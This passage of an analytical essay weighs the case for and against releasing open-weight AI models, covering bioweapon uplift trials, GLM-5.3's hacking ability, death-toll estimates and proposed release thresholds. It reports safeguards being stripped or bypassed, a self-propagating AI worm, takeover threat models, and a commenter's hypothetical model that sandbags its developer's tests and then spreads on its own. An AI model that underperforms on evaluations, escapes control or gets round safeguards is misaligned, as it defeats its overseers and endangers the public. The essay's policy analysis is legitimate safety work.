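1a3orn's prediction about temporary rules remains untested because the restriction that people expected never came. In 2023, one commenter thought a ban on open models above GPT-4's level was quite possible within two years, but anyone can now download much stronger models. Lambert and Xu (2026) still saw a risk in June, warning in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that the new enthusiasm in Washington for regulating AI could lead to a ban on open models, possibly by accident.

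### Better experiments on biological uplift

The researchers who ran the hackathon had hoped that a controlled study by RAND, an American research institute, would help settle the question about current models. In that study, published in January 2024, teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

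Later models did better at planning. In a trial that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The groups were small, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the trial had an internet-only control group, which the hackathon had lacked.

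Carrying out a plan is harder to study. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 and published it in February 2026. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience several weeks to attempt harmless tasks resembling steps in a virology project. About 5 percent of those with language models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

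Together, the two trials give some support to both sides. They suggest that models now pass 1a3orn's test about substitutes, at least for written plans, and that practical skill remained a serious obstacle for beginners in 2025. The laboratory result is weaker evidence about people who already have training, and it may not hold for newer models. Open models have since reached the general level of the closed models tested in these trials. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

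Developers may also be able to publish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. 1a3orn had pointed out that if extra virology training did nothing for Spicy, a developer could leave virology out of the training data and release the model safely. *Deep Ignorance* tested a similar approach by removing material related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, according to the EA Forum post *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* (2026). The models scored near chance on tests of this knowledge and kept their general abilities. Even after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, they scored well below unfiltered models. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

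This partly provides the kind of safeguard Kaufman was looking for, one that survives release. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for example through a search tool. No defence in the study held up when an attacker combined this method with fine-tuning. The models were also far smaller than the leading open models of 2026.

### GLM-5.3 and hacking

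The case for withholding weights depended on predictions about biology in 2023, but by 2026 its advocates could point to an existing model with strong hacking abilities. Lambert, who defends open models, drew the same distinction in April in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He described the biological risks people had raised around GPT-4 as more hypothetical, and found it harder to judge the prospect of an open model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview.

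Such a model arrived within months. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company at first gave access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with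 their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers or governments distrust open ones. According to Lawfare, an anonymous source told Axios that leading labs or their allies lobby the Trump administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models, though Amodei has said that Anthropic never advocated a ban.

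Other testers support the finding about capability. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

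The comparison of safeguards matters less than it seems. Even if GLM-5.3 had refused every request in Anthropic's tests, someone with the weights could still have trained the refusals away, as the developers of Spicy did. Stronger refusals would mainly have stopped people who lacked the skill to do this, and only until somebody shared an altered copy.

There is less evidence of actual harm. Blanco reports that Lambert noted on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its developer, so investigators might not know which model they used.

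Later that month, a series of critical software flaws known as "Black October" came to light. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought the strain on security teams looked like a sign that the system was working, since more people were helping to repair the internet. At least some of the flaws are poor evidence against open weights. The Next Web (October 2026), in "PHP rushes out emergency patches...", reported that security researchers had found two flaws in the programming language PHP with the help of OpenAI and Google models.

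Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, had argued in July that restrictions would hurt defenders more than attackers. He said defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. He wanted closed models with strong hacking abilities to be widely available but monitored, and American labs to release open models more aggressively. But he accepted that open models can be more useful to attackers than closed ones, because attackers can remove safeguards and add skills.

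Kaufman's argument is weaker for hacking than for biology. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, but programmers can fix the flaws it finds, and a fix can reach many computers within days. A period of restricted access helps them do this. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai ended its own restriction after two weeks, so a company can keep a self-imposed limit temporary, but this is little evidence of how long a government would keep one.

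### What the 2026 post asks for

The EA Forum post describing *Deep Ignorance*, written for people in biosecurity policy, makes a cautious call for restriction. It repeats the usual warnings about removable safeguards and unmonitored private use, but its only recommendations are more funding for research on safeguards built in during training and "serious policy discussions" about under what conditions developers should publish increasingly capable models.

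Those requests would not stop any release. They are milder than both Kaufman's hope in 2023 that developers would withhold the next round of models and Amodei's call for compulsory tests of every sufficiently capable model. The post does not specify which abilities should keep a model closed or who should decide.

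## The middle position of release now and restriction later

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research says which abilities should keep a model closed, and he does not include helping amateurs make biological weapons. He published *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* in June 2025, shortly after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. Greenblatt suspected that other companies' models could do the same (he gave OpenAI's o3 a 35 percent chance), and asked whether it would be bad if an open-weight model could too.

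### The expected death toll

Greenblatt estimates that open models at this level would kill about 100,000 more people a year than if developers kept all such models closed and put strong safeguards on them. This is an average over possible futures, in which most years pass without a disaster and a rare one kills millions. Most of the estimated deaths come from a higher chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise that chance by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year.

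Greenblatt does not multiply these numbers, and their product falls short of his total. A 0.1 percent chance of 30 million deaths averages 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people, or both would have to increase by less. Greenblatt gives some reason to expect pandemics worse than COVID-19 on average, since a few could be extremely deadly. He also worries that a heavily publicized early attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States.

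He calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One commenter thought 0.1 percent was too low. Another doubted the whole scenario, because terrorists already have cheap ways to kill many people and rarely use them. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the EA Forum copy of the post, used the record since 1900 to estimate that epidemics and pandemics kill an average of 2.36 million people a year at today's population. Greenblatt's figure would raise that by about 4 percent, and Grilo had little idea whether this was too much or too little. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal estimates based on expert surveys but thought they were not yet public.

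He also estimates the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million. He doubts that publishing the weights would benefit the economy by that much more than selling access to the same model would. If nothing else were at stake, he would oppose release.

### How small a benefit would offset it

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks release at this level is probably good on balance, because he expects AI takeover to kill far more people than bioterrorism and thinks open models make takeover less likely. Like Millidge, he thinks the weights help safety researchers outside AI companies. Release also shows the public more clearly what AI can do, which he thinks would help against other dangers too, such as a small group using AI to stage a coup. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30 percent, and expects takeover and other AI risks to kill perhaps 20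 percent of humanity on average.

The post does not compare that 20 percent risk with the 100,000 deaths a year from open models, but 20 percent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion deaths, or 16,000 times as many. A year of releases would offset the deaths it caused if it reduced expected deaths from AI by one part in 16,000, from 20 percent to 19.9988 percent. If the dangerous models circulated for five years before defences caught up, the reduction would have to be five times as large, which is still tiny. Even at Pope and Belrose's estimate of a 1 percent risk, a reduction of one part in 820 would offset a year's deaths.

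However, an equally small effect in the other direction would reverse this conclusion. If the releases raised expected deaths from AI by one part in 16,000, they would add another 100,000 expected deaths to the first 100,000. Greenblatt says one way this could happen is if outsiders use open models to make AI more capable, though he adds that open models might also slow progress by cutting into the big companies' profits. Commenters suggested that North Korea, which probably can't build a frontier model, might be able to fine-tune one, and that a pandemic could make governments worse at making decisions just when AI requires good ones.

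Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, so Greenblatt's conclusion rests on his judgment that open models help more than they hurt. He admits he doesn't fully justify that judgment, because it depends on "tricky quantitative questions" about safety research and public awareness. The arithmetic does show that someone who shares his fear of takeover should spend more time on those questions than on the exact death toll from bioweapons.

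### Why he would not campaign for either side

Greenblatt won't campaign for these releases because they would impose "a large tax in blood" in return for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively towards everyone else. He would object less if an impartial body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, made the decision.

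But he thinks people who worry mainly about takeover would be making a mistake if they campaigned against release. They would be opposing something that probably helps their cause, and starting a difficult fight, since open models are popular. By campaigning he means activities such as lobbying, writing op-eds and organising lab employees, so people can still say that they think a release is bad. One reply to his post showed the hostility he wanted to avoid. A reader from outside the field called much AI safety work "self-serving nonsense" that happened to suit the leading companies.

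Greenblatt would rather have campaigners press companies to be honest, test their models properly and keep their promises. He thinks people should hold a lab to a promise not to publish models that help amateurs make weapons, but shouldn't ask a lab without such a policy to adopt one. A campaigner who enforces the promise may therefore prevent a release that Greenblatt considers beneficial. He says the lab can instead weaken the policy openly and explain the real downsides.

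Greenblatt also wants developers of open models to reduce the death toll. He guesses that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, which would reduce 100,000 deaths to between 33,000 and 50,000. Companies that make DNA to order could eliminate most of the remaining risk by screening orders and checking who their customers are, but only while AI is helping amateurs and not yet inventing new weapons.

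### When each writer would stop

Greenblatt, Millidge and Ngo have all said what would make them less willing to accept releases. Ngo gave his conditions in a Twitter thread that he copied to LessWrong. It is dated 31 July 2024 on the site's index page *Open Source AI*.

| Writer | What would change their view | Open models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt (2025) | Models significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster | Close, and possibly there |
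| Greenblatt (2025) | Models can copy themselves, adapt and keep going without human help | Partly, in a simulated network |
| Millidge (2023) | Open models push the frontier and outcompete the leading labs' models | No |
| Millidge (2023) | Developers release code for capable agents that can escape their users and survive on the internet | Researchers built something similar but withheld key details |
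| Ngo (2024) | Open models look likely to catch up, in which case Ngo favours a compulsory disclosure period of fixed length before release | The gap is a few months, and disclosure is voluntary |

Greenblatt is less sure about a further condition, that models significantly speed up research into new biological weapons. He would also oppose a release that revealed important training methods that competitors did not know.

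The best evidence on research speed comes from closed models. In April, Greenblatt (2026) estimated in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* that AI had made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. His breakdown implies that algorithmic progress was about 1.2 to 1.3 times faster, which was below his threshold. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported after an investigation inside Anthropic that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times faster. Algorithms are only one part of overall progress, so they must have sped up by more than the total. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating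 AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress is two to three times faster. Anthropic has therefore probably passed Greenblatt's threshold with its internal models, although it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Open models are not far behind those. On the general index that Raschka used, Amazon's Ergo matches Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much a model at that level helps. METR randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, or about 1.8 times as fast.

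That is one task, and research as a whole speeds up less than its easiest parts. Closed models also tend to be more robust and generally useful than open models with similar scores, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), so an open model may help less than its score suggests. None of these studies directly measured the speed-up from an open model. Still, anyone who accepts Greenblatt's threshold should expect open models to cross it within months, if they haven't already.

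Researchers led by Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto tested something close to the replication condition. In June 2026 they described a computer worm that runs on open-weight models and changes its method of attack as it moves through a network. It runs the model that plans its next infection on machines it has already infected, so it doesn't depend on an AI company's servers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, wrote that self-sustaining AI viruses "are here". But the team ran the worm only in an isolated virtual environment and withheld key technical details, according to CyberInsider's *Researchers built AI worm that can adapt to infect diverse devices*. The team has not shown that the worm could survive on the real internet while people tried to remove it. Millidge's condition is about developers releasing the code for such an agent, which this team did not do, though other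 people can download open models and try to write the rest themselves.

Ngo would be less alarmed than the other two. He accepts that rogue AIs may spread across the internet but doubts they would gain much power that way. He worries more about AIs that seize power from inside influential institutions.

Open models do not lead the frontier, so Millidge's other condition is not met either. At the start of December, the best open model was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Raschka's index. But Millidge also said his whole opinion depended on open models trailing "by a significant margin", and a gap of about three months does not seem significant.

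The gap is also much shorter than Ngo wanted. He hoped open models would stay a year or two behind, to give the world time to prepare, and believed in 2024 that they already were. That was doubtful even then, because about a week before his thread Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind by Raschka's measure.

### Disclosure before release

Ngo credits the idea of a disclosure period to Sam Marks, whose *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023) proposed treating new models the way security researchers treat software flaws. Researchers who find a flaw in widely used software commonly tell the people affected, wait for a repair and then publish. Google allowed 90 days for repairs when it found a way to break SHA-1, an old method of verifying data. Under Marks's proposal, evaluators would first look for new harms, using every tool a future user might have, including fine-tuning.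 The developer would then disclose the findings, and could publish the weights once society had protected itself.

Marks set no deadline for building defences, so a model with a dangerous ability that nobody can defend against would stay closed. A commenter objected that the plan would ban open models in practice, because the list of possible harms is endless, small developers could not afford the evaluations, and nobody would have an incentive to finish the defences. Marks, who only half endorsed the proposal, had conceded that it might become a ban if dangerous abilities arrived soon. If they arrived slowly, it would amount to testing a model and then releasing it.

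Ngo wants a fixed period because he expects red tape and special interests to prolong an open-ended one. A fixed period suits software, which people can repair in weeks, but it helps much less with biology, because setting a deadline doesn't make people resistant to a new virus. Ngo calls the human body a "roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". Z.ai's two weeks of testing GLM-5.3 with security partners resembled a short version of Ngo's plan, but the company chose the length itself.

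*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the American startup Thinking Machines, proposes widening access in stages. A developer would start with options such as monitored API access, fine-tuning on its own servers and access for vetted defenders, then publish the weights when the evidence supports it. This gives the developer some chance to find a dangerous ability before publishing the weights, which can't be undone. But the developer still judges its own evidence, and the company admits that the stages must move quickly because AI is advancing quickly.

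### Alexander's argument for waiting

Greenblatt tolerates releases because he thinks they help, while Scott Alexander is neutral about them because he expects governments to act in time without his help. In his August 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander first argues that open models add little to the risk of AI takeover. He says that nobody, including the companies, knows how to align AI yet, so hobbyists are not undermining a working solution. If the companies do find one, he says, their aligned models will be about six months ahead of any dangerous open model and can use that time to warn people and plan a defence.

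He finds misuse more troubling, but thinks the public resists measures to prevent a disaster and overreacts once a small one has happened. He concludes that safety advocates should demand action in advance only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this applies to AI takeover, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was sure to win, but not to hacking. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage and governments to ban open models long before the internet collapses. He would be surprised if defenders with AI held the criminals off, but he thinks the possible benefits of open models justify letting defenders try.

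Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most attacks by people outside governments have killed nobody, and he argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. Anthrax letters that would have killed one person will then kill two, and the government will panic. He acknowledges that attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no attempt while AI's effect is still small, but he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier.

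This is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's numbers. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, while nearly all the deaths Greenblatt expects come from a pathogen that does. If the added chance of a pandemic is a few tenths of a percent a year, several years would usually pass without one, and the first successful attack could be the catastrophe. Alexander's view is more convincing for hacking, where attacks are common and most of the damage is recoverable.

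The six-month figure is also uncertain. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* supports it for hacking, but the general gap is shorter. Alexander's plan for dealing with AI takeover also requires the companies to have aligned their models before the six months begin, because an unaligned model can't be trusted to warn anyone.

### Whether a late stop would work

A ban imposed after the first disaster cannot recall the model that caused it. It can only prevent the release of better models, and only if it binds the developers who would release them. Most of the strongest open models come from China, where an American law could not stop publication. Altered copies are also easy to find. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on the download site Hugging Face that had been explicitly fine-tuned to remove safeguards.

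Greenblatt's partial answer is that large companies and governments probably won't want to publish models once they pass his thresholds, though he allowed that a company might have commercial reasons to do so. The releases of late 2026 make his guess look doubtful. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, both near his threshold for AI research. Governments have not intervened either, and Mozilla reported in September that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

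Testing may not reveal when to stop releasing open models. A commenter on Greenblatt's post described a model that deliberately performs badly in its developer's tests, gets released as harmless, and then spreads on its own. The commenter wanted some people to call such releases a terrible idea in advance, so that they would have credibility afterwards. Another LessWrong post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t...*, opposes regulating open models today but calls for people to work out their options, possibly including global rules, before the risks become extreme.

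Others would restrict releases early to set a precedent for later, more dangerous models. Greenblatt rejects this because campaigners would be putting a lot of effort into a demand they don't much believe in, for a small and uncertain gain. He isn't sure that campaigning against open weights is productive at any level of capability. But releases also set precedents. Thinking Machines decided to publish its Inkling models mainly because they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It called such a finding "important but not sufficient", but a less careful developer could treat it as sufficient, and each release would then make the next one easier to justify. Someone who plans to restrict releases at a later threshold has to explain how this pattern would end.

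### Access to closed models

Greenblatt's case would also weaken if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He says this would make the benefits of open weights "substantially lower". Outsiders could then do much of the same research. The remaining benefit would be mostly public awareness, and a good API may be enough for that.

The research benefit may already be small. A commenter on Greenblatt's post said that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large models. Someone replied that they did use models with 70 billion parameters and would move to bigger ones, but still saw a "substantial chance" that further open models would basically not matter.

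METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders examine its work closely, though Anthropic withheld much of what they found from the public report. PhD students and hobbyists are unlikely to get such access. If companies reliably gave it to them, with freedom to publish, Greenblatt would have much less reason to accept 100,000 expected deaths a year.
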